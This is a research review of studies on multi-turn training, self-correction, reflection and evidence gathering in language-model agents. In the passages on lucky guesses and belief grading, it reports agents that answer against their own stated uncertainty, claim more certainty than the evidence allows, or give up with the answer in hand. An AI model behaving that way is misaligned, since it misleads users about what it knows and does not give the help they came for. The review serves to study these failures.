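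Liu, Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the same base model and a similar message. They tried three rewards: full reward for a right answer in any turn, the same reward but with only the last response trained, and a reward that shrinks with each turn. When the model had eight turns, none of these gave it a clear advantage over ordinary single-turn training. All three lowered its score on independent attempts, though the shrinking reward lowered it least.

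The first reason for the disagreement is that the papers compared the models differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave their own model five tries in sequence, with feedback, but gave the single-turn model five independent tries without it. Feedback rules out wrong answers, so the model has fewer left to choose from. Liu, Song and colleagues tested both models both ways. When Liu, Wang and colleagues gave every model five turns with feedback in a further experiment, the gain from multi-turn training was a little over 6%.

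The problems also differed in difficulty. Liu, Song and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems on which a trained model has few mistakes to correct. When Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their 3B model on GSM8K, their method gained only 2.3 points, from 93.0% to 95.3%.

Multi-turn training improved first attempts in one study and worsened them in the other. The rewards may explain part of this difference. If a right answer earns full reward in any turn, training does little to favor answering correctly in the first turn.

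In the second study, Liu, Song and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. Eight independent attempts should then be nearly identical, so their score is close to that of a single attempt. The single-turn model scored about the same over eight turns, which suggests that it gained little from retrying. This result fits the repetition in the other study.

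Together, the two studies support a modest benefit from "try again" training on problems hard enough to need a second try, but neither tests self-correction in the strict sense.

### The lucky-guess problem

An agent that can gather evidence has to decide at every turn whether to gather more or answer. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this decision using visual puzzles. In one puzzle, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent can lift one cup at a time before it names its answer. If it has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, cups 2 and 4 are equally likely, so a guess is right half the time. Lifting either cup would show where the cylinder is.

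Suppose also that the cylinder is under cup 4. An agent that guesses "cup 4" gets the same outcome reward as one that lifts another cup before answering correctly, while an agent that guesses "cup 2" gets nothing. The two guessing agents had the same evidence and committed equally early, but training encourages the correct guess and the two lifts before it, and discourages the wrong guess and the same two lifts.

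Over many episodes, an outcome reward should still favor looking, because a guess earns 0.5 on average and a careful agent could earn nearly 1. But the signal is noisy, and it weakens further when the agent misreads what it sees, because careful episodes then fail too. In Sin and colleagues' runs with GRPO, 19% to 53% of groups had no successful episode after 50 updates and so provided no signal.

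Grading the agent's statements against the true answer does not solve the problem, because the agent would learn to claim more certainty than its evidence allows. For example, before it acts, the agent might write "Possible: cups 2, 4", which is exactly what the evidence supports. A judge who knows that the cylinder is under cup 4 would give a higher score to "Possible: cup 4".

### A reward based on the evidence

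Sin and colleagues therefore reward the agent according to what it could know at each step. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs. During training, a simulator keeps track of the posterior, which is the probability of each possible answer given the evidence so far. In these puzzles, an action always has the same result for a given hidden answer, so each observation either excludes an answer or leaves it possible. If answer *k* is still possible, its posterior is

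$$\frac{P_0(k)}{\sum_{j} P_0(j)}$$

where *P*<sub>0</sub> is an answer's probability at the start and the sum covers every answer *j* that is still possible. Excluded answers get 0. The four cups start at ¼ each, and after the two lifts they stand at 0, ½, 0 and ½.

The simulator then estimates the value of each available action. The value of answering depends on the chance of being right, and the value of looking again depends on what the agent could do after seeing the result. The simulator uses these values to construct a "teacher" that nearly always takes the best action, and the agent's reward for an action rises with the probability that the teacher would take it. With two cups left, lifting either one scores about 0, while answering scores −7.42 whether or not the answer is right. Lifting another cup after the evidence has settled the answer lowers the score very little, so the reward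 mainly discourages early answers.

Training also compares several possible next turns from the same point in an episode, so the agent never gets credit for an easier puzzle or a luckier first lift. It can get that credit when training compares whole episodes.

Sin and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on one group of puzzles, which included Minesweeper and the cups. They tested the models on new puzzles from this group and on two benchmarks not used in training. In one, the agent sees a large picture through a small window, and in the other, it controls a simulated robot in a kitchen. Over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the new reward raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 points. Outcome rewards lowered it by 1.0 point with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO.

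The share of answers that came too early fell from 76–87% in the untrained models to 44–46%. An answer counts as too early if the most likely option still has a posterior below 95% (or, in the kitchen tasks, if the agent has not yet made all the required observations). The table shows how episodes ended for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B, over all three benchmarks:

| How the episode ended | Untrained | Outcome reward (GRPO) | Posterior reward |
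|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with enough evidence | 11.0% | 9.3% | 36.1% |
| Right, but too early | 11.5% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| Wrong and too early | 74.8% | 77.1% | 32.4% |
| Wrong despite enough evidence | 1.7% | 1.5% | 14.1% |
| No answer | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

About half of the untrained model's right answers came before it had enough evidence. Outcome training didn't reduce the number of early answers, right or wrong. The posterior reward reduced both kinds, but the model now failed to answer in 9% of episodes and more often misread sufficient evidence.

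### Better timing, not better judgment

With the same level of evidence, the trained agents were no more accurate than the untrained ones. Sin and colleagues split the gain in accuracy into a part from answering with more evidence and a part from using the same evidence better. The first part was +26.7 points on the training puzzles, +15.8 in the window puzzles and +31.8 in the kitchen. The second was −8.5, −2.8 and +0.3 points, respectively. The trained agents gathered more evidence because they kept looking for longer, not because they chose more informative actions.

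Training made agents act more consistently with what they wrote. When untrained agents had to list the remaining possibilities before each action, they answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their list still contained several answers. After training, the figure was 0.1% to 2.2%. A user who sees only the final answer would not know that the untrained agent had just listed several possible answers.

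Training did not consistently make the lists more accurate, and when an agent narrowed its list to one answer, that answer was often wrong. Rewarding the lists directly did not help. On the training puzzles, agents given this extra reward answered almost every time their list named a single option, even if the evidence still allowed others. Agents trained without it were more cautious in such cases, and their accuracy was at least as high.

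These results come from fairly small models and from tasks in which each action can reveal something new. The method also needs a simulator that knows the hidden answer and can list all the alternatives, at least during training. No simulator can do this for most factual questions. The method would also help little when a model only reasons, as in the question about Athens. The second turn adds no observation there, so a posterior based on the evidence would stay the same even if the reasoning changed a lot.

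### Continuing after the answer is found

Some agents keep searching after they have found what they need. *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, describes an agent that searches a collection of documents to answer difficult questions. On 87 questions, the untrained model (GLM 4.5 Air) and two trained versions all found every document they needed. The untrained model averaged 91 searches per question, most of them after it had the documents. One round of reinforcement learning reduced the average to 52 and a second reduced it to 32, while accuracy rose from 53% to 64% and then 71%.

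This training rewarded the agent for its answers, so outcome rewards can improve the decision to stop. The result may differ from the puzzles because the agents behaved differently before training. The untrained search agent often used all 200 of its allowed steps without answering and so received no reward, whereas the puzzle agents nearly always answered and were sometimes right by luck.

But the training also made the agent stop too early in some cases. On a question with five conditions, the trained agent committed to an answer after 57 steps in one attempt and after only 7 in another, without confirming the last condition. It also gave up early more often, in one case declining to answer after 13 searches although the documents it had found contained the numbers it needed. The Databricks researchers suggest that the agent may have learned to associate short searches with correct answers,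 which an outcome reward would not correct as long as the association usually held.

Agents may also keep searching after recognizing that it is useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search tool that could fail without warning and return unrelated paragraphs. When the tool failed, the agents called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions. When forced to answer, it got 114 of them right, but when given the choice, it answered only one.

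Changing the prompt mostly changed when the agents stopped and did little to make them stop because of the evidence. When Zhang and colleagues told the smaller models how many actions they had, the models tended to answer on the last one. Doubling the limit from 8 to 16 moved their answers to the sixteenth action without making them more successful. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode answered early on 97% of the questions where the tool never worked, but it also gave up too quickly on a tool that recovered. When only the first two results were bad, it answered before seeing a real result on 47% of the questions.

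Training on outcomes did not solve this problem. When its search tool was failing, Search-R1, an agent trained with PPO to use a search engine, searched until its limit on 45% of questions, and it was no more likely to stop after a longer run of failures. A simple rule in the software worked better. Once an agent had judged five results in a row useless, it could only answer. The rule raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 points for four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and raising the limit no longer delayed their answers.

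The same question arises within a single turn, where a model may go on reasoning after it has settled on its next action. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, leave the reasoning model unchanged and train a small add-on to decide when to interrupt it. They stopped recorded reasoning every 16 tokens, asked for a forced action and noted whether it matched the action after the full reasoning. A separate model with 1.7 billion parameters reads the text so far, and the add-on uses its output to decide whether to stop. Its reward is

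$$R_t = \gamma^t y_t$$

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the action at checkpoint *t* matches the final one and 0 otherwise, and γ is slightly below 1, so that waiting has a small cost.

On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, this method cut Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning by 42%, and its success rate stayed about the same (42.8% instead of 43.0%). Without any reasoning, the model succeeded only 13.2% of the time. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further and train agents to skip reasoning on turns where their earlier reasoning is still enough. This saved 32% to 80% of reasoning tokens on four benchmarks at comparable success rates.

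Oh and Lee's add-on learns to predict what the model would have done after its full reasoning, whether or not that would have been right. If the full reasoning ends in a mistake, training rewards the add-on for reaching the same mistake sooner.

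## Do later turns correct mistakes or confirm the first answer?

Another look at an answer raises accuracy only if it fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. The net gain is the share of all answers that go from wrong to right, minus the share that go from right to wrong. Both shares can be large while accuracy hardly moves. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, criticize its own answers and then revise them:

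| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 21.75% | 13.25% | 35% |
| Wrong at first | 12.75% | 52.25% | 65% |
| Total | 34.5% | 65.5% | 100% |

Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on 26% of the questions. Accuracy fell by only half a point because these changes nearly cancelled out, so the drop understates how much the model changed its answers.

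Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the same sum with two rates. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, then

$$\text{net gain} = (1-a) \times \text{recovery rate} - a \times \text{harm rate}$$

Haiku's recovery rate was 19.6% (12.75 of 65 wrong answers corrected) and its harm rate was 37.9% (13.25 of 35 right answers spoiled). Because it started with almost twice as many wrong answers as right ones, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

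The formula also shows why accurate models have less to gain. Among the 29 open models that Zhang tested, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35% of its wrong answers on grade-school mathematics, and Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35% of its wrong answers on yes/no questions about a text. The smaller model spoiled 19% of its right answers and the larger one only 5%. Even so, the smaller model gained 25.5 points and the larger one lost 1.1, because their first answers were right 17% and 89% of the time. With the larger model's two rates, revision lowers accuracy whenever more than about 87% of the first answers are right. (A first score of 17% is very low for such easy problems, so part of the smaller model's gain may come from having more room to work rather than from finding mistakes.)

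The wording of the request to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions to revise the same first answers to the yes/no questions. All five lowered average accuracy, though the neutral one lowered it least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

### Asking the same question again

Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for extra rounds in *Think Twice*. They gave the model the question again with its previous answer and asked it to "please re-answer". They left out the reasoning behind that answer, so the model had to solve the problem again. The table shows accuracy in the first and second rounds. LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems, QwQ-32B is an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and the last three models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

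| Model | 2024 AIME | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7% → 82.0% | 97.6% → 97.6% | 74.0% → 74.8% | 65.3% → 67.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.3% → 82.1% | 97.2% → 97.8% | 65.9% → 67.2% | 63.0% → 64.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.0% → 75.1% | 96.0% → 96.3% | 60.1% → 61.3% | 57.0% → 57.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.9% → 58.4% | 93.4% → 93.9% | 49.2% → 49.4% | 35.0% → 36.7% |
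| AM-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.8% → 76.7% | 96.2% → 97.2% | 62.3% → 62.8% | 58.3% → 60.2% |

No score fell, but eight of the 20 changes were smaller than one point. The largest gain, 3.9 points for AM-Distill-Qwen-32B on the AIME, amounts to about one more problem solved out of 30. QwQ-32B reached 83.1% on the AIME after two more rounds. Tian and colleagues compared each round with the one before it, not with a vote over independent attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than from seeing the old answer.

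The second round was also shorter, with QwQ-32B's AIME responses falling from about 13,600 tokens to 9,600. Tian and colleagues counted fewer uses of "but", "wait" and "maybe" and concluded that the model had become more confident. These words also became rarer when the answer was wrong both times, so if their decline does indicate confidence, the model became more confident in wrong answers too. But "therefore" also declined by a third, so the change may only reflect shorter text.

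Tian and colleagues tried to train a model to correct its wrong answers, but its accuracy did not improve. They fine-tuned AM-Distill-Qwen-32B on about 100,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had kept re-answering until it was right. Average accuracy in the second round was 73.5% with this training and 74.2% without it.

### What happens after the first candidate answer

Models also reconsider within a single stretch of reasoning, often continuing for thousands of tokens after they reach an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this continued reasoning. They collected 3,427 attempts from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked every line in each attempt that gave a candidate answer. Human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates in a sample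 of 100 attempts.

Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

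These numbers make reflection look less useful than it is. When the first candidate is right, a reflection should confirm it. Qwen3-8B's first candidate was right 81.2% of the time on average, so most of its reflections had nothing to fix. Its final accuracy was 3.5 points higher, at 84.7%, so it must have fixed at least 18% of its wrong first candidates. The share of reflections that correct a mistake is lower than 18% partly because one attempt usually contains several reflections.

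Stopping early therefore lowers accuracy. When Kang and colleagues ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer, the model used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell by 3.8 points, and by 5.8 points on the 2025 AIME. They then trained a small model to predict from the question alone whether reflection would help, and let the reasoning run to the third candidate when it predicted that it would. Compared with full reasoning, this used 24.5% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

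The models also allocated their reflection poorly. Mistral's Magistral-Small averaged 9.3 candidate answers per attempt on MATH500, where its first candidate was right 94% of the time, but only about four on the much harder AIME. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) similarly reports that Qwen3-8B reflected no more often on harder problems, and that much of its reflection repeated checks of intermediate results.

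*Think Twice* and *First Try Matters* report similar numbers, although they seem to disagree. A second round added an average of 1.0 to 1.8 points over the four tests, no more than reflection added within one round. Both gains are small compared with the differences between models' first-answer scores.

### Results on newer models

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems. One of the two models then reviewed each program without running it and submitted a final version.

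| Writer | Reviewer | Programs fixed | Programs broken | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5's review of its own work is one of the clearest successes of self-correction in a recent model. Opus 4.7 gained nothing from the same procedure. It had only 10 failed programs to fix, and it fixed three but broke three others. Even the best pairing of writer and reviewer did no better than Opus 4.7 writing alone.

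Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one did, and suggests that the stronger model's remaining errors are "deeper". In the code reviews, GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 failures and Opus 4.7 fixed only 3 of its 10. This fits the idea, but ten failures are too few to test it.

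Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, followed eleven models through 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of letters stand for a word or phrase. They compared the first answer in the visible reasoning with the final one. Five of the models are shown here:

| Model | First answer right | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 15.9% |
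| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 42.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 58.4% |

All eleven models ended with more right answers than they started with, but only Qwen 3.8 Max corrected more than a sixth of its wrong first answers. These figures cover only attempts in which both the first and final answers were visible. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible reasoning averaged 105 characters per puzzle, compared with about 19,000 for Kimi K3, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have made and corrected many mistakes in reasoning that wasn't visible.

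Guo and colleagues also looked at where corrections failed. They scored each stage of the reasoning on its answer, its use of the puzzle's clues and the fit between the two. The models dropped between 8% and 60% of the better interpretations they found, depending on the model. In 33% to 67% of the attempts where a model pointed out a conflict between its answer and the clues, it made no effective revision afterwards.

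### Why reflection can still be useful in training

If reflection rarely changes an answer, training a model on long reflective examples might be wasteful. Kang and colleagues tested this with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the correct answer came up more than six times. They built six training sets with increasing amounts of reflection by cutting each solution at its first through sixth candidate answer and having the model that wrote it add a conclusion from there. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered about half as many problems (3,405) as the set with the least (6,754).

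Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on sets of solutions that differed in how much reflection they contained. With solutions from Qwen3-8B, training on the most reflective set led to accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the least reflective one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points and later corrections for 0.3. With solutions from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers added 2.65 points and later corrections added 1.15.

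Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections can be useful as training examples even when they don't change the answer, because they show the model several ways of solving the same problem. For example, a solution might reach 38 by algebra and then check it by counting cases. A model trained on that solution can learn both methods and use either on its first try at a new problem.

Their definition may also miss some self-correction. If a model corrects a mistake partway through a derivation, before stating any candidate answer, the correction counts as part of its first answer. Training on reflection could have made such corrections more common, but the text before the first candidate did not get longer, which is some evidence against this.

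Training on more examples of successful correction did not help. Kang and colleagues took about 6,000 problems for which they had one solution that fixed a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of corrective solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points between the mixtures, with no consistent trend. With every mixture, the candidate answer that followed a wrong one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time.

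Reinforcement learning also improved first answers more than later reflection. When Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training, first-answer accuracy had risen by 7.7 points in the 7B model and 4.6 points in the 32B model, while the contribution of later reflection had risen by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Kumar and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they rewarded only the second of two attempts.

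### Mistakes carried over from earlier turns

In a conversation, a wrong early answer can also make later answers worse. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model could solve and split them across several messages. In one version, the user asks for a total and then supplies the numbers, one per message. In another, the user gives the whole problem with some wrong numbers and corrects them later. The model responds after every message, so it often commits to a line of reasoning before it has the right information.

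Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the causes of wrong final answers. It attributed 70% to 90% of them to the tested model's earlier responses, which were either wrong or became misleading once new information arrived. The remaining errors began in the last turn. The final response resembled the one before it about equally often whether the earlier conversation had led to a right or a wrong answer. The model seemed to reuse its earlier reasoning regardless of its quality, which Chen and colleagues call contextual inertia.

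The range of 70% to 90% applies only to multi-turn errors on problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it had all the information at once. Chen and colleagues excluded other problems, which removed most cases in which the problem itself was too hard.

Their remedy uses the model's better performance on the complete question as an "anchor". They merge all the user's messages into one question and train only on conversations where the model does worse than it does on the merged version. The reward for a final response *m* of *T* tokens is

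$$R = R_v + \frac{1}{G}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(m_t \mid \text{merged question}, m_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

Here *R<sub>v</sub>* is the outcome reward and *G* is the number of responses in the group. The part in parentheses is the probability that the original model would write this response to the merged question, and the exponent adjusts for length. A response scores higher if it resembles what the model would have written without the misleading history. Dividing by *G* keeps this term small compared with the reward for a correct answer.

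The table shows average accuracy over the two kinds of mathematics conversation and one kind of programming conversation, although all the training was on mathematics.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only (GRPO) | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.9% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% | 65.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8% | 47.3% | 49.8% |

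Most of the gain came from training on such conversations with an ordinary outcome reward, and the anchor added 1.7 to 5.3 points. It also worked almost as well as the full method without correct answers to check against. After training, final responses still resembled good earlier responses but were less like bad ones.

The remedy would do little for an episode in which the model only reasons, because the merged question is the same as the original and the model has no better performance to imitate. However, *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that a wrong draft in the context leads models toward errors with a similar structure, even when they are told in the prompt that it is wrong. Fine-tuning and cleaning up the context helped, but accuracy stayed below that of a fresh start.

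Discarding the earlier reasoning is also only a partial solution. Guo and colleagues took puzzles on which a model had a wrong answer and had noticed a conflict with the clues. They had it continue either with its earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle, the evidence and the conflict. Without the earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.8 Max kept its wrong answer 9% of the time instead of 48%, but it reached the right answer only 16% of the time instead of 11%. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer 25% of the time instead of 57%, and reached the right one 18% of the time instead of 10%. Both models mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. Removing the reasoning also led to more errors on puzzles where the earlier answer had been right. The same trade-off applies to methods such as InftyThink+, which discard the reasoning and keep a summary.

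### When checking is easier than solving

Revision works best when a model can check an answer more easily than it can find one. Stav and colleagues tested this with logical formulas, asking the model to assign true or false to each variable so that the whole formula was true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them is simple. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had gained nothing on the multiple-choice questions, improved from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Mistral Large improved from 34.6% to 65.0%. Across the tasks in their reasoning benchmark, gains were also larger where two other models had rated the answers as easier to verify.

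These results conflict with the broad claim in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) that a model without outside information cannot reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer, so revision amounts to generating the answer again. The paper's experiments partly support this claim. When five models revised their answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions, their accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points, while human participants improved from 83% to 88% on average. When the models guessed the star ratings of film reviews, all five got worse on the second try, while the humans again improved.

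But the argument holds only if more computation cannot improve an answer. A logical formula contains all the information needed to solve it, and a model that has not found the solution can still get closer by working longer. The claim is more plausible for film ratings, because a review does not fully determine the number its writer chose.

Open-ended tasks can make revision look more effective than it is. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, without copying any from published tests. Other models graded the questions, and the original eight then had to explain what was wrong with each failed question and replace it. The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

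Only failed questions went back for revision, so the score could not fall. Even without insight into the errors, a second try would have raised it to about 41% if each replacement had the same 23% chance of being valid as a first attempt. Asking only for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection, and reasoning models gained no more than other models.

When a replacement failed, it had the same kind of fault as the original in 85.4% of cases, compared with 74.7% expected by chance given how common each fault was. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and wrongly reasoned that it was not part of the published tests. On its second try, it chose the same riddle and gave the same justification.

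On multiple-choice questions, models can have the opposite problem and hardly change their answers. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six small and mid-sized models the same questions with and without answer options and let them revise up to five times. With options, the models kept most of their right answers but rarely fixed wrong ones. Without options, they changed their answers more often, which helped at first, but later rounds turned more and more right answers into wrong ones. In both formats, accuracy usually stopped improving after one or two rounds.

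The answer format does not settle why the two studies' results differ, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched between right and wrong on 26% of Stav and colleagues' multiple-choice questions but on only 17% of those without options. Stav and colleagues had the model criticize its answer before revising it, while Rahmani and colleagues only asked it to review its previous responses. A request for criticism may lead a model to find fault even with a right answer.

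## Does longer reasoning make factual answers truer, or only more frequent?

A model that revises its answer has already decided to give one. On factual questions it can also abstain, and longer reasoning may change how often it answers as well as how often it is right. Suppose a model gets the same 100 questions twice, first with a small reasoning budget and then with a large one:

| Reasoning budget | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
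|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Large | 48 | 37 | 15 | 11 | 71% |

With the large budget, accuracy rises from 40% to 48%, but the model abstains 25 fewer times and gives 17 more wrong answers along with the 8 more right ones. When it doesn't get a question right, it now usually gives a wrong answer, whereas before it usually abstained. The large budget is better only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one.

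Some published scores hide this trade. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, comes with an F-score:

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

Here *c*, *i* and *n* are the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The F-score is 50% for the small budget and 52% for the large one. So when the same answers are scored in three ways, the large budget has higher accuracy, almost the same F-score, and a lower value for right minus wrong answers.

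### Finding facts the model has stored

Reasoning helps with a proof because each step leads to the next. It is less obvious why it helps a model name the club where the band Oasis first played, since there is nothing to work out. One possible reason is that the model has stored the fact but cannot always retrieve it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the fact and having it complete the sentence or answer a question, without reasoning. They then checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage. For a fact like the one about Oasis, two questions would ask for the club and two for the band that first played there. To count as recalling the fact, the model had to answer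 each of the four correctly more than half the time.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points on facts from popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 points on the others.

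The test may overcount the facts a model has stored, because the passage may help the model guess a fact it never learned. Calderon and colleagues also left out responses that were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, which made up less than 5% of the total. The results show that reasoning helps models recall more facts, but they provide little evidence on whether models can tell when to abstain, because the models almost always answered.

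Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two ways that reasoning improves factual accuracy. One is extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with filler, the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with answering directly, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Writing the words only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching the model into thinking mode. On SimpleQA, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, and the benefit began to shrink at about 4,000.

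In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that having a model write a row of dots before answering did not help, but models trained to reason may have learned to use the extra tokens regardless of what the text contains.

Filler never did as well as real reasoning, however, and much of the difference comes from the second mechanism, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. Recalling related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then took the facts from its reasoning, removed the statement that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning turned off. The model still answered correctly. Meaningless text of similar length did not have this effect.

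Across the two sets of questions, a short list of such facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. The main measure of benefit was the chance that at least one of up to 100 attempts was right. This is a good measure of what a model can reach, but a user who gets only one answer benefits less.

### When reasoning brings in false facts

A model that recalls related facts while reasoning can also invent some. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check every fact in 100 reasoning traces per question. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

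Hard questions could explain part of this gap, because they may lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers without one causing the other. But a difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question. Keeping only traces with correct facts would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3%. The checker used the web and the model did not, so this gain is not self-correction.

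Reasoning can also make a model get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly without reasoning. Asked which country administers Christmas Island, a Qwen3 model answered "Australia" in non-thinking mode. In thinking mode it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom". Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted such cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. The percentages in the table are shares of all questions.

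| Qwen3 model | Wrong directly, right with reasoning | Right directly, wrong with reasoning | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% | 6.9 points |
| 4B | 12.2% | 5.8% | 6.3 points |
| 8B | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2 points |
| 14B | 10.5% | 6.8% | 3.7 points |
| 32B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 4.0 points |

The 8B model answered 52.2% of the questions correctly without reasoning, so about one in seven of those answers were no longer correct after reasoning, while about a quarter of the other questions gained a correct answer. Some of these changes are probably chance, since a model that samples with some randomness would also change a few answers between two runs in the same mode. When reasoning lost a correct answer, the trace often contained expressions of doubt such as "Hmm, not sure".

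To reduce this damage, Wang and colleagues changed the groups of attempts that GRPO compares. For each question, the model makes six attempts with reasoning and two without. Suppose both direct attempts are right, but only two of the six with reasoning are. Each wrong attempt then has an advantage of −1, compared with −0.71 in a group of only the six, so training discourages it more strongly. The right attempts with reasoning get +1 instead of +1.41. If both direct attempts are wrong instead, right attempts with reasoning get a larger advantage than they would in the group of six.

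This training method raised the 4B model's average accuracy over six sets of questions from 22.8% to 25.5%, while ordinary GRPO with only reasoning attempts reached 23.3%. The 8B model went from 27.6% to 29.6%, compared with 27.9% for ordinary GRPO. The 4B model hardly improved when trained on random questions instead of ones where the two modes differed clearly. Abstaining scored no better than a wrong answer, as with an ordinary outcome reward.

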